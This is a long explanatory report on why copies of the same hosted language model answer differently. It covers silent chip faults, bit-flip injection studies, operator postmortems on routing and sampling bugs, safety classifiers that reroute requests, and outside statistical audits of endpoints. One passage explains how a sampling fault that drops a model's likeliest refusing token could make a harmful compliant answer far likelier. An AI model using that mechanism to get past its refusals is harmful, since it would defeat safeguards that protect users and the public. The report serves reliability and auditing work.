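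Comparing a suspect chip with a healthy one works only if two healthy chips would give identical results. Zheng and colleagues found that rerunning a job on a different number of GPUs changed the loss more than a faulty GPU did. ByteDance therefore fixes the order of operations throughout training, which changes the time per step by less than 0.01%. Serving is harder to make repeatable because batch sizes keep changing.

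Repeating every computation would be too expensive, so Lei and colleagues use checksums to find suspicious ones. Suppose a chip multiplies these two matrices:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], AB = [19 22; 43 50].

The rows of AB sum to 41 and 93. Multiplying A by the row sums of B, 11 and 15, gives the same totals: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a faulty circuit returns 51 instead of 50, the second row of AB sums to 94, which doesn't match the 93 calculated from A and the row sums of B.

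Rounding also causes small mismatches, which can hide a fault. An injected error had to be roughly 10,000 times larger to be as easy to detect with BF16 checksums as with FP32 checksums. The system by Lei and colleagues uses FP32 checksums, then repeats suspicious computations and compares the results bit by bit. It slowed production training by 0.86%.

### Real faults during training

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and ran the same training on both. Healthy machines gave identical results, so any difference came from the fault.

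In one experiment, the researchers corrected the faulty machine's results after each attention or feed-forward step so that errors could not accumulate. Nine of the 15 machines made errors in the forward pass, the part of training that a served copy also runs. On the worst machine, an average of 2.9% of the numbers produced by attention were wrong, compared with about 6 in 100 billion on the mildest of the nine. Errors came in bursts separated by long gaps. One machine that rarely failed in this experiment failed at every step in another with fewer checks, so the checking may have prevented some errors by making the chips less busy.

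Without corrections, the training loss stayed almost the same as on healthy machines, but the weights drifted apart. The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on several question-answering tasks. On one task, most faulty machines produced models that scored about 90%, like the healthy machine's model, but one faulty machine's loss jumped near the end of training and its model scored zero.

Errors made in training become part of the weights file that the operator copies to every server. They can make a model worse, but they can't cause differences between served copies. A temporary arithmetic error during serving can't change the weights, but it can persist in the stored results for earlier tokens and in the text already written.

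### Injected faults in served models

To measure how chip faults affect a model's answers, researchers deliberately change numbers while the model runs on healthy hardware. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) tested three models with about 4 to 8.5 billion weights on 13 tasks, using greedy decoding and FP16. Each run flipped one bit, either in a number the model had just computed or in a stored weight. The table gives average accuracy on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and HumanEval (programming tasks).

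| When the bit flips | BoolQ, computed number | BoolQ, weight | HumanEval, computed number | HumanEval, weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flip | 83.7% | 83.7% | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| While reading the prompt | 82.8% | 82.1% | 40.2% | 38.2% |
| While choosing the first token | 79.5% | 83.1% | 38.5% | 37.4% |
| Later in the answer | 83.7% | 83.7% | 42.0% | 41.9% |

The results for BoolQ and HumanEval include the largest average drops in the study. On BoolQ, the first token decides the answer, so an error while the model generates that token lowers the score by 4.2 points, a net loss of about one correct answer in 20. Later errors do no harm. On HumanEval, a damaged weight does more harm than a single wrong computation because the damage affects every later token.

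The effect also depends on which bit flips. An FP16 number has one bit for its sign, five for its exponent and ten for its digits. The following examples start from 0.5.

| Bit flipped | Result |
|---|---|
| Last digit bit | 0.5005 |
| First digit bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

Huang and colleagues found that certain exponent bits cause most of the damage in FP16.

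Errors in the last three or four layers did more harm than errors in earlier layers, because later layers can partly correct those earlier errors. The most sensitive operation in the last layer was the down-projection, which condenses a long list of numbers into a shorter one. Flips there lowered BoolQ accuracy by 7 to 10 points.

Huang and colleagues score answers only as right or wrong, so their results do not separate nonsense from fluent wrong answers. They did see the DeepSeek model sometimes switch from English to Chinese, which could easily be mistaken for a software bug. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, found that faults did more harm on tasks requiring more complex reasoning. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that accuracy scores can make models look resilient when their text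 shows that they are not. A brief error that changes one token probably leads to a fluent wrong answer, because the model continues normally from the wrong token. Nonsense is more likely when a fault keeps recurring or damages a weight.

Real faults often do more than flip a single bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the individual logic gates of a GPU and found that single-bit flips were a minority. Other faults changed several bits, set numbers to zero or produced infinities. The errors tended to recur at regular intervals, as they did on the GPU that Lei and colleagues traced.

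Fleet studies count faulty parts rather than bad answers, and injection experiments guarantee an error in every run. Estimating how often faulty chips spoil answers requires three numbers:

chance of a bad answer = chance that the copy has a faulty chip × chance of an error during an answer × chance that the error spoils the answer.

Suppose 3% of copies have a faulty chip and 5% of errors spoil an answer. If each faulty chip makes one error per 3.9 million answers, about one answer in 2.6 billion goes wrong across the fleet. If each faulty chip makes an error in every answer, about one in 670 goes wrong. The result therefore depends largely on how often faulty chips make errors, and the evidence for that rate comes from training rather than serving.

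None of these studies traces a bad answer from a named public model to a faulty chip. NVIDIA's *Silent errors in large scale LLM training* calls the effects of silent errors on large-scale training and inference "poorly understood". The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that such answers are rare, because they are hard to confirm. An operator would have to notice the bad answer, know which chips produced it and compare those chips' results with those of healthy chips.

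## What operators' incident reports show

Only the operator of a hosted model can trace a bad answer to the chips, software and settings that produced it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of doing this, in some cases after weeks of public complaints. These accounts are the best evidence that copies of well-known models have malfunctioned in public use, because the companies' engineers could inspect the servers, undo a change and see whether the problem stopped. But the companies are describing their own mistakes, and outsiders can check few of the figures.

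### ChatGPT, 20 February 2024

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began answering some users with sequences of words that made no sense. OpenAI's status log, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), shows that the company posted its first notice at 11:40 p.m. and announced seven minutes later that it had identified the problem. It reported normal operation at 7:14 the next morning, about seven and a half hours after the first notice. The log doesn't include the time of the first bad answer.

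OpenAI traced the fault to an optimisation that introduced a bug into the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. It wrote that the model "chose slightly wrong numbers" or, more technically, that kernels gave incorrect results "when used in certain GPU configurations".

OpenAI's phrase "slightly wrong" is hard to take literally. If it meant token numbers, those are only labels, so the number next to the right one can stand for an unrelated word. If it meant the logits, the errors must have been much larger than ordinary rounding errors, which mostly swap nearly tied tokens that would both have made sense. In either case, a few wrong tokens early on could make the whole answer go wrong.

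The kernels failed only in certain configurations, so two people who asked ChatGPT the same question that night could have received a sensible answer from one copy and nonsense from another. OpenAI doesn't name the configurations, the model or the optimisation, and it doesn't give the share of answers or users affected. The incident is good evidence that a kernel bug can affect some copies and not others, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

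Faults that produce nonsense are also the easiest to notice. Anthropic's faults the following year mostly left answers readable, and the company took weeks to find them.

### Short requests on long-context servers

In its postmortem of September 2025, Anthropic describes three faults that overlapped in August and early September.

| Fault | Claude models | Dates | Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router sent short requests to long-context servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September | Anthropic's own, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI |
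| TPU setting raised improbable tokens | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August for Opus, to 2 September for Sonnet | Anthropic's own |
| Token selection dropped the likeliest token | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August; rollbacks on 4 and 12 September | Anthropic's own |

The first fault began on 5 August, when the router started mistakenly sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for Anthropic's upcoming context of one million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over the available servers, accidentally increased that share. It peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic calls the resulting answers degraded but doesn't explain why these servers handled short requests badly.

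The risk of misrouting depended heavily on where a customer had bought access. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, compared with the initial 0.8%.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. That figure seems far too high beside 0.8%, but people send many messages. If the router had picked a wrong server independently for 0.8% of messages, the chance that a user with 45 messages got at least one bad one would have been

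1 − 0.992^45 ≈ 30%.

At the rate of the worst hour, two messages would have been enough for a chance of 29%.

Anthropic's routing is sticky, so a conversation that started on the wrong server was likely to stay there. If a user sends 45 messages in nine conversations of five messages each, and the router chooses a server once per conversation, it makes only nine choices for all 45 messages.

| | Independent routing | Fully sticky routing |
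|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one misrouted message | 30% | 7% |
| Average number of misrouted messages among users who have any | 1.2 | 5.2 |

The number of misrouted messages is the same in both columns, but sticky routing concentrates them on fewer people. Anthropic's system was between the two. Anthropic's 30% figure therefore includes both users who got one slightly worse reply and users who spent a long session on the wrong server, and the company doesn't say how many were in each group. The second group had good reason to believe that Claude had become worse, while colleagues who used the same model on the same day saw nothing unusual.

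### A setting that raised improbable tokens

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its own API, through which programs send requests to Claude. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in their context. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

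Ordinary rounding errors are too small to make an unlikely Thai token likely. Suppose the token has a probability of one in a million at temperature 1. To give it an even chance, a fault has to multiply its odds by about a million, which means raising its logit by ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. That is 221 times the spacing between BF16 values in the range 8 to 16. Anthropic's usual top-p limits would also normally remove such an unlikely token. So if a model doesn't usually mix languages, one stray Thai word is much stronger evidence of a broken copy than one factual error, which a working copy can easily produce by chance.

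Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September and added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Those tests should catch Thai in an English answer. The same kind of fault could also produce an improbable English word, which the tests would miss and a reader would probably take for the model's own mistake. The postmortem does not include the share of requests this fault affected, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did more or less harm than the misrouting.

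### The missing top token

The third fault came from an older bug. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that their TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround.

The cause was a mismatch in precision. Claude's software calculated the probabilities of the next token in BF16, but the part of the TPU that processes lists of numbers works in FP32. The compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to FP32 to save time but left others in BF16. As a result, two operations that should have selected the same token as the most probable could select different ones.

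A simplified example shows how a token can be dropped this way. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.0039 apart, so a probability of 0.9000 is stored as 0.8984. Suppose one operation finds the highest probability in FP32 and gets 0.9000. A second operation reads the BF16 values and keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.9000. It drops the top token because that token's BF16 value is 0.8984.

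In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite of the token-selection code that fixed the mismatch. The engineers believed they had removed the root cause, so they also removed the December workaround, which had been hiding a different bug. This bug was in approximate top-k, an operation the servers used to find the most likely tokens quickly. The operation is designed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates, where they hardly matter. On TPUs, with certain batch sizes and model configurations, it sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most likely token.

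After a token drops out, the server rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens so that they add up to 1 again.

| Token | Correct probability | After the top token drops out |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.40 |

Both remaining tokens become ten times as likely. In general, removing a top token whose probability is p multiplies the probabilities of the others by 1 / (1 − p), so the factor is 2 when p is 0.5 and 100 when p is 0.99. The bug therefore changed the probabilities most where the top token had been most likely. The second most likely token often fits the sentence too, so the answer can be fluent but contain a wrong name or number.

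A fault of this kind could also make a rare harmful answer common. Suppose a model starts its reply to a dangerous request with the same refusing token 99.9% of the time. If the server drops that token, every other possible first token becomes a thousand times as likely, including any that begin a compliant answer. Much of the remaining 0.1% may consist of other ways to refuse, which would limit the damage. Anthropic reports no such case, but a dropped token could raise the odds of a rare bad output far more than small rounding errors can.

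Batch size changes with traffic, so a bug that appears only at certain batch sizes can make quality vary with load even though nobody intended it to. A user who thought that Claude was worse at some hours could therefore have been right, even if the drop in quality was not deliberate. Anthropic writes that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. This describes its policy, and nothing in the postmortem contradicts it.

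Anthropic's evidence for this fault is strong, but stronger for some models than for others. Its engineers wrote a short program that triggered the top-k bug on a TPU but gave correct results on a CPU, and sent it to the team that maintains the compiler. They confirmed that the bug had affected Haiku 3.5, and user complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with it. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

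Anthropic then switched to an exact top-k operation and standardised some other calculations on FP32, which made the system slightly slower. This fix also slightly changed the copies' behaviour. Anthropic notes that the exact operation may include or exclude different tokens near the top-p limit, and that a few users may want to adjust their top-p setting.

### Why the search took weeks

Users began to complain in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late in the month. It fixed the router on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and rolled back the last affected token-selection code on 12 September.

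One reason for the delay is that the early fault was too small for ordinary tests to detect. If a correctly routed copy solves 80% of a set of problems, a misrouted one solves only 60%, and 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average falls by 0.16 points. On a test of 1,000 problems, chance gives the score a standard error of about 1.3 points, so detecting that fall with any confidence would take roughly 250,000 problems. At 16% misrouting, the average would fall by 3.2 points. A test of 1,000 problems might detect that, but only if the engineers ran it during the affected hours and sent it through the public router, because a test sent directly to a correctly configured server would not encounter the routing error.

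Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety tests, performance measurements, spot checks and trial deployments to small groups of servers. It admits that it depended too much on noisy evaluations, which missed the decline that users described. It also says that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, if a dropped token puts an error into a program, the model may correct it a few lines later. The final answer then passes the test, even though the user saw the error.

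Because the faults overlapped, symptoms and their rates varied across models and services, and the pattern looked like random decline. The overlap also weakened the most natural test of a repair, which is to undo a change and see whether complaints stop. When Anthropic rolled back the TPU setting on 2 September, the other two faults were still active. Complaints had surged on 29 August, but the engineers didn't at first connect them with that day's load-balancing change, because such changes are routine.

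The top-k bug was also hard to study directly. Its behaviour varied with the operations that ran before and after it and with whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's privacy rules restrict engineers' access to users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often knew that someone had complained but could not read the exchange. This protection is reasonable, but it makes debugging harder because reproducing a fault usually requires the exact request.

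Anthropic has developed evaluations that better separate working implementations from broken ones. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve the public and to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy. The continuous tests would have helped most with the routing fault, since only a test that takes the same path as users' requests can expose one. Even with all three changes, the company could still miss a fault that affects a very small share of answers, and it still asks users to report bad ones.

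### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI received similar complaints that autumn about Codex, its programming assistant, after it launched the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025. Neither its staff's experience nor its main product statistics showed an obvious decline. The company still assigned engineers to investigate for a week and published the results as *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025).

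The team first added a feedback command that let engineers trace a reported conversation through OpenAI's systems to the exact hardware that had produced the answers. They began to sort through more than 100 reports a day and moved all employees to the setup that customers used. They also removed more than 60 feature flags and planned to remove 80 more. These flags turn pieces of software on for some requests and off for others, so two requests to the same model can be handled differently.

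They found several small problems, two of which arose on the serving side, but no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

The first concerned hardware. The team tested each type of hardware separately and found slight performance problems on some of its older machines. It also trained statistical models to predict whether users kept using Codex from hour to hour, based on hardware, server group, time of day, software version and other features. The results gave some support to the hardware finding, and OpenAI removed the affected machines.

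This is a rare public admission that one operator's copies on different chips differed measurably in quality. The direct tests are better evidence of this than the link between hardware and continued use, since users might leave older machines because they are slower, even if the answers are no worse. Tibo doesn't give the type of hardware, the size of the difference or its cause, which could have been a kernel, a number format or damaged chips.

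The second problem was in constrained sampling, which restricts the model to tokens that fit a required format. A bug in OpenAI's version produced token sequences unlike those the model was trained on, and the model sometimes switched languages mid-sentence. In the published example, an English explanation of some code continues in Korean. OpenAI believes the bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions. If it affected sessions independently at that rate, someone with 100 sessions would have at most a 22% chance of encountering it.

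Claude's stray Thai characters came from a TPU configuration, Codex's Korean text came from a sampling bug, and the Chinese text in Huang and colleagues' tests came from flipped bits. An unexpected change of language is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, but it isn't enough to identify the cause.

Most of the other findings involved the conversation or the tool around the model. When a conversation nearly fills the context, Codex asks the model to summarise it and starts again from the summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. Over time, more sessions used compaction, and tests confirmed that results got worse with each compaction. The model also sometimes deleted and recreated a file after failing to edit it, which could lose work if something interrupted the second step. Both problems would occur even on a copy of the model without faults.

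The team also checked whether the text reaching the model had changed. It compared the raw tokens sent by software versions from several months and found two extra newline characters around the description of the available tools. After further analysis, it concluded that these did not affect performance. Other investigations would benefit from making this comparison before assessing the answers' quality, because it distinguishes a change in the input from a change in the copy.

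### Claude Code in spring 2026

A model can seem to get worse even when every copy works correctly. In March and April 2026, many people complained that Claude had become worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The API and the servers behind it were unaffected.

The first change, on 4 March, lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Effort is a setting that influences how long the model works on a problem before it answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results in much less time for most tasks. The company explained the change within the product, and users could reverse it, but most kept the default. After more complaints,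 Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

The second was a bug in a change that Anthropic deployed on 26 March. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that it can see why it made a particular edit. The change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. By then the server would have discarded its stored results for the earlier tokens and would have to process the whole conversation again, so a shorter text would be quicker and cheaper. But the software then deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. Claude had less and less record of its decisions, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

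The repeated deletions also kept changing the text, so the server couldn't reuse its stored results. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

The third change, on 16 April, added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of internal tests. During the investigation, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Because only the prompt changed, this comparison isolates its effect. The result would be more convincing if Anthropic had also published the number of tests and their margins of error, since the score on one of many tests can fall by a few percent by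 chance.

All three changes altered what the model received, so any healthy copy given the same tokens and settings would have been just as likely to answer badly. In the 2025 faults, by contrast, the request was sound, but either the copy was faulty or the router chose the wrong one.

Users could not see this difference. In both years, some people had serious problems while others had none, and the trouble came and went. In 2026, someone who took a long lunch could return to a forgetful assistant, while a colleague who had worked straight through noticed nothing. Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. It had described the server faults in almost the same way seven months earlier.

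Unlike in 2025, when the API itself was faulty, requests sent straight to the API in 2026 bypassed the three changes. A developer who saw a decline only in Claude Code therefore had a clue that the problem was in the product.

Detection was slow again, for partly different reasons. Two unrelated experiments hid the caching bug from Anthropic's staff, many of whom were using a different version of Claude Code from the public one. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and it passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later gave its own models the faulty code changes to review, along with the other code needed to understand them, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

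The company promised to control changes to system prompts more tightly and to run a broad set of tests on each model. It also promised to release changes more gradually and have more staff use the public version. OpenAI had already had more of its staff use the public version of Codex. Both companies had learned that they can't reliably judge customers' experience from employees' experience if employees run different software.

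### Gaps in the companies' accounts

An operator's first explanation can be incomplete. On 9 September 2025, Anthropic reported two faults in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), and described both as resolved. Its postmortem eight days later added a third, a TPU configuration that put foreign characters into answers. Engineers had rolled back that configuration a week before the 9 September notice, and Anthropic didn't explain in the log why it was left out. One of the two faults described as resolved was the routing fault, but according to the postmortem, the fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September.

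Anthropic reported that one routing fault affected 0.8% of requests overall, 16% of requests in the worst hour, and 30% of Claude Code users. Any one of these figures would have given a much less complete picture than all three. Anthropic published no percentages for the other two faults, and OpenAI gave none for ChatGPT in 2024, so readers cannot calculate how often users met a broken copy in those cases.

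The published reports show that routers, compilers and kernels have all caused bad answers to reach the public, but the number of reported incidents is only a minimum. Anthropic writes that it doesn't normally share this much detail about its systems, and that it made an exception for the 2025 faults because of their scope and complexity. A fault that made a few answers slightly worse, without producing a pattern that users noticed, would probably never lead to a report. Companies that explain their mistakes can also look less reliable than companies that stay silent.

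Outside evidence can sometimes support an operator's account of an incident. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become measurably shallower. These symptoms fit lower effort and deleted reasoning, and they are good evidence that the decline was real. However, session files record only the user's side, so they can't confirm that the servers were healthy.

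Operators' motives are even harder to check. InfoQ quotes a reader who suspected that Anthropic had deleted old reasoning to cut its own costs and was using delays as an excuse. Processing less text saves the operator money, and Anthropic mentioned both shorter waits and lower costs for users in its explanation. The technical explanation for the forgetfulness does not depend on the motive.

### Requests sent to another model on purpose

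Some differences in behavior under one model name are deliberate. Operators use classifiers, smaller automated systems that label text, to detect sensitive or dangerous requests, then send them to a different model from the one the user selected.

In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had first chosen. In OpenAI's tests, its reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the system chose the model separately for each message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

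A user who did not ask could therefore receive answers from two models in one conversation and mistake the change in tone for a fault. The destination also changed. In a later safety document, OpenAI states that such conversations go to GPT-5 Instant, to provide help more quickly, if the user has selected GPT-5 Auto or a model that doesn't reason at length.

OpenAI introduced another kind of rerouting with GPT-5.3-Codex, which it released on 5 February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman called it the company's first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity on its scale of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says automated monitors look for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model that is less capable at cybersecurity. The company expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic but gave no figure, and acknowledged that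 legitimate work would sometimes trigger the monitors.

When OpenAI wrote that page, only the latest test version of its command-line program notified users of rerouting. OpenAI planned to add the notice to other programs within days, and the API's request logs showed which model had responded. Some of the checks also applied to whole accounts instead of single requests. A programmer using another program could have selected GPT-5.3-Codex and received answers from GPT-5.2 without any notice, and the result would have looked like a weaker copy of the new model.

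Operators can also block requests instead of rerouting them. For some newer models on its API, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access after suspicious cybersecurity activity and return an error code. The customer gets no answer, but can't mistake another model's answer for one from the model they requested.

Anthropic went furthest in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. Fable has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a model available only to selected partners, but it has extra safeguards. For most flagged topics, Fable's requests went visibly to the older Opus 4.8. Requests about building advanced language models received different treatment. The original description, which Willison (2026) quotes, said that users would not see these safeguards and that Fable would not hand the request to another model. The safeguards would instead make its answers less effective, by one of three methods:

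- changing the prompt;
- adding steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that push the model's intermediate results in a chosen direction;
- using a small set of additional trained weights.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

These methods would have made some answers worse by design, even though no fault had occurred and the model's name and main weights file were the same. This kind of difference is the hardest to recognise from outside. An engineer who got poor advice on designing an AI chip could not have known whether the model lacked the knowledge or the serving system had suppressed it.

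After protests from researchers, Anthropic reversed the decision within days. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them for weaknesses, while it could aim hidden ones more narrowly and release them sooner. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The revised *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that the first version modified Claude's capabilities while it ran, and adds that early prototypes had caused repeated failures of reasoning. It no longer contains the 0.03% estimate.

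Two months before Fable's release, Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Code that it never intentionally degrades its models. The hidden safeguard was narrow and had a safety purpose, but it made some answers worse by design. A company's assurance about how it serves a model is therefore best read as a description of its policy at the time.

Anthropic now labels such switches in its apps. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, flagged biology and chemistry requests to Fable go to Opus 5, and requests about offensive hacking techniques go to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the Opus model until the user switches back. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar arrangements for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

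The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, search results and remembered details from earlier conversations. Two people can therefore type the same question and get answers from different models if one of them has attached a document that triggers a check. On the API, Fable switches automatically only if a developer turns that on. Otherwise, a blocked request returns a reason.

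Even labelled switches between models affect what a test of a named model measures. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Mythos and Fable have identical weights, and Anthropic attributes Fable's lower scores on certain tests to its safeguards, including the switch to Opus. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. An average score for Fable 5 can therefore include answers from two models, in proportions that depend on the questions.

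## Audits of endpoints from the outside

Customers can't inspect an operator's servers, but they can send an endpoint requests and study the answers. If the model has published weights, they can run a reference copy with known weights and settings and check whether the endpoint answers the same way. For a closed model sold through a reseller, the developer's own endpoint can serve as the reference.

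Two identical copies often give different answers because sampling is random, so an auditor has to collect many answers from each copy and test whether the two sets could have come from the same distribution.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the reference copy and the endpoint several times each, then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. Let A(R, R) be the average count for pairs of reference answers, A(E, E) the average for pairs from the endpoint, and A(R, E) the average for mixed pairs. The test calculates

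D = A(R, R) + A(E, E) − 2 × A(R, E).

If both sets come from the same distribution, mixed pairs agree as often as the others, so D averages zero. If the distributions differ, mixed pairs usually agree less often, which makes D positive.

Suppose the reference copy answers "the red car" and "the red bus", and the endpoint answers "the old car" and "the old bus".

| Pair | Matching positions |
|---|---|
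| Both reference answers | 2 |
| Both endpoint answers | 2 |
| "the red car" and "the old car" | 2 |
| "the red car" and "the old bus" | 1 |
| "the red bus" and "the old car" | 1 |
| "the red bus" and "the old bus" | 2 |

The mixed pairs average 1.5 matches, so D = 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. To judge whether 1 is large, the auditor ignores where the four answers came from and divides them into two pairs in every possible way. Two of the three ways give D = 1, so this result is no evidence of a difference.

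More answers make it easier for the test to distinguish a real difference from chance. If five reference answers all contain "red", five endpoint answers all contain "old", and the other words are the same throughout, only one of the 126 ways to divide the ten answers into two groups of five gives a D as large as the observed one. Chance alone would produce a D that large less than 1% of the time.

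Gao and colleagues also tried counting only answers that match exactly. That works poorly with few samples, because two long answers are rarely identical even when they come from the same copy.

The test's median power, the chance that it flags a copy that really is different, was 77.4% with an average of 10 answers per prompt. The experiments used five Mistral and Llama models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Each model continued 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. The altered copies used 4-bit, 8-bit or FP16 numbers instead of FP32, or added a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own text.

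The test was much worse at detecting FP16. That makes it unsuitable for detecting every numerical change, but the result is consistent with the experiments in which rounding had little visible effect on sampled answers. For most customers, a test that ignores changes of that size is more useful than one that flags them.

Other changes were easier to detect. After the researchers trained Llama-3 8B for one pass over 1,000 code examples, the test had a better than even chance of detecting a difference in how the model continued Wikipedia articles. The test always detected when one model was replaced by another, except within the Llama family, where it detected some replacements only about 75% of the time.

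### The Llama endpoints of summer 2024

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies for four of Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 models. They accepted an endpoint if its answers were compatible with Meta's weights at either FP32 or FP16. They repeated each test on ten samples and flagged the endpoint if at least half of the results were significant at the 1% level.

| Provider | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
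|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |
| Azure | 4 | 0 |
| Deepinfra | 4 | 0 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Together | 4 | 0 |

Each audit cost less than a dollar. The 11 flags date from one summer more than two years ago, so they don't show how the same companies' services behave today.

At the time, only two of the nine providers disclosed a change that could affect the answers. Fireworks said it reused stored answers for similar requests, and Together said it quantized models. Together's endpoints still passed every test, so passing doesn't prove that a host runs the original weights at full precision. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together and that no provider saw the results before publication. The researchers published their code and a million model answers, so others can check the method.

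A large difference from the reference can suggest that a host substituted another model, but sampling settings can also cause one. On this measure, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was as far from the reference as OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo was. The published samples point to sampling settings as a possible cause. Perplexity's three continuations of a passage about a book of film interviews all gave the publisher as St. Martin's Press and the year as 1988, while three from the reference varied much more. The right weights would produce such uniform answers with a lower temperature or stricter trimming of unlikely tokens. The researchers requested temperature 1 but could not confirm that each host used it.

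D is also a rough guide to how much two endpoints differ in quality. On a set of programming tasks, D explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between endpoints. Two endpoints that both fail nearly every task can still have a large D if they fail in different ways.

### What makers and users of open-weight models found

Developers who publish their models' weights depend on hosts they don't control, and users may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, therefore released a verifier that sends the same requests to different hosts and compares the resulting tool calls. A tool call is structured text that a model generates to make other software do something, such as search a database. It has to name a real tool and have the right fields filled in, so a program can check it. Moonshot published the results for each host.

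The company extended the verifier for Kimi K2's successors to six tests, which take about 15 hours to run. It also found that hosts had been misusing decoding settings, such as the temperature. A wrong setting can lower a model's score even if the weights and arithmetic are correct, and a host can fix it in minutes once someone points it out.

The developers of vLLM investigated poor tool-call results for Kimi K2 and traced errors to chat templates. For example, if a template omits the marker for the start of the model's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying, which looks from outside like the work of a weaker model.

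In August 2025, soon after OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, found that the same gpt-oss model scored differently on different hosts. Such comparisons matter to customers because they measure whether answers are right. However, a short test needs many repeats. Yuan and colleagues found that changing the batch size alone can shift its score by a few problems.

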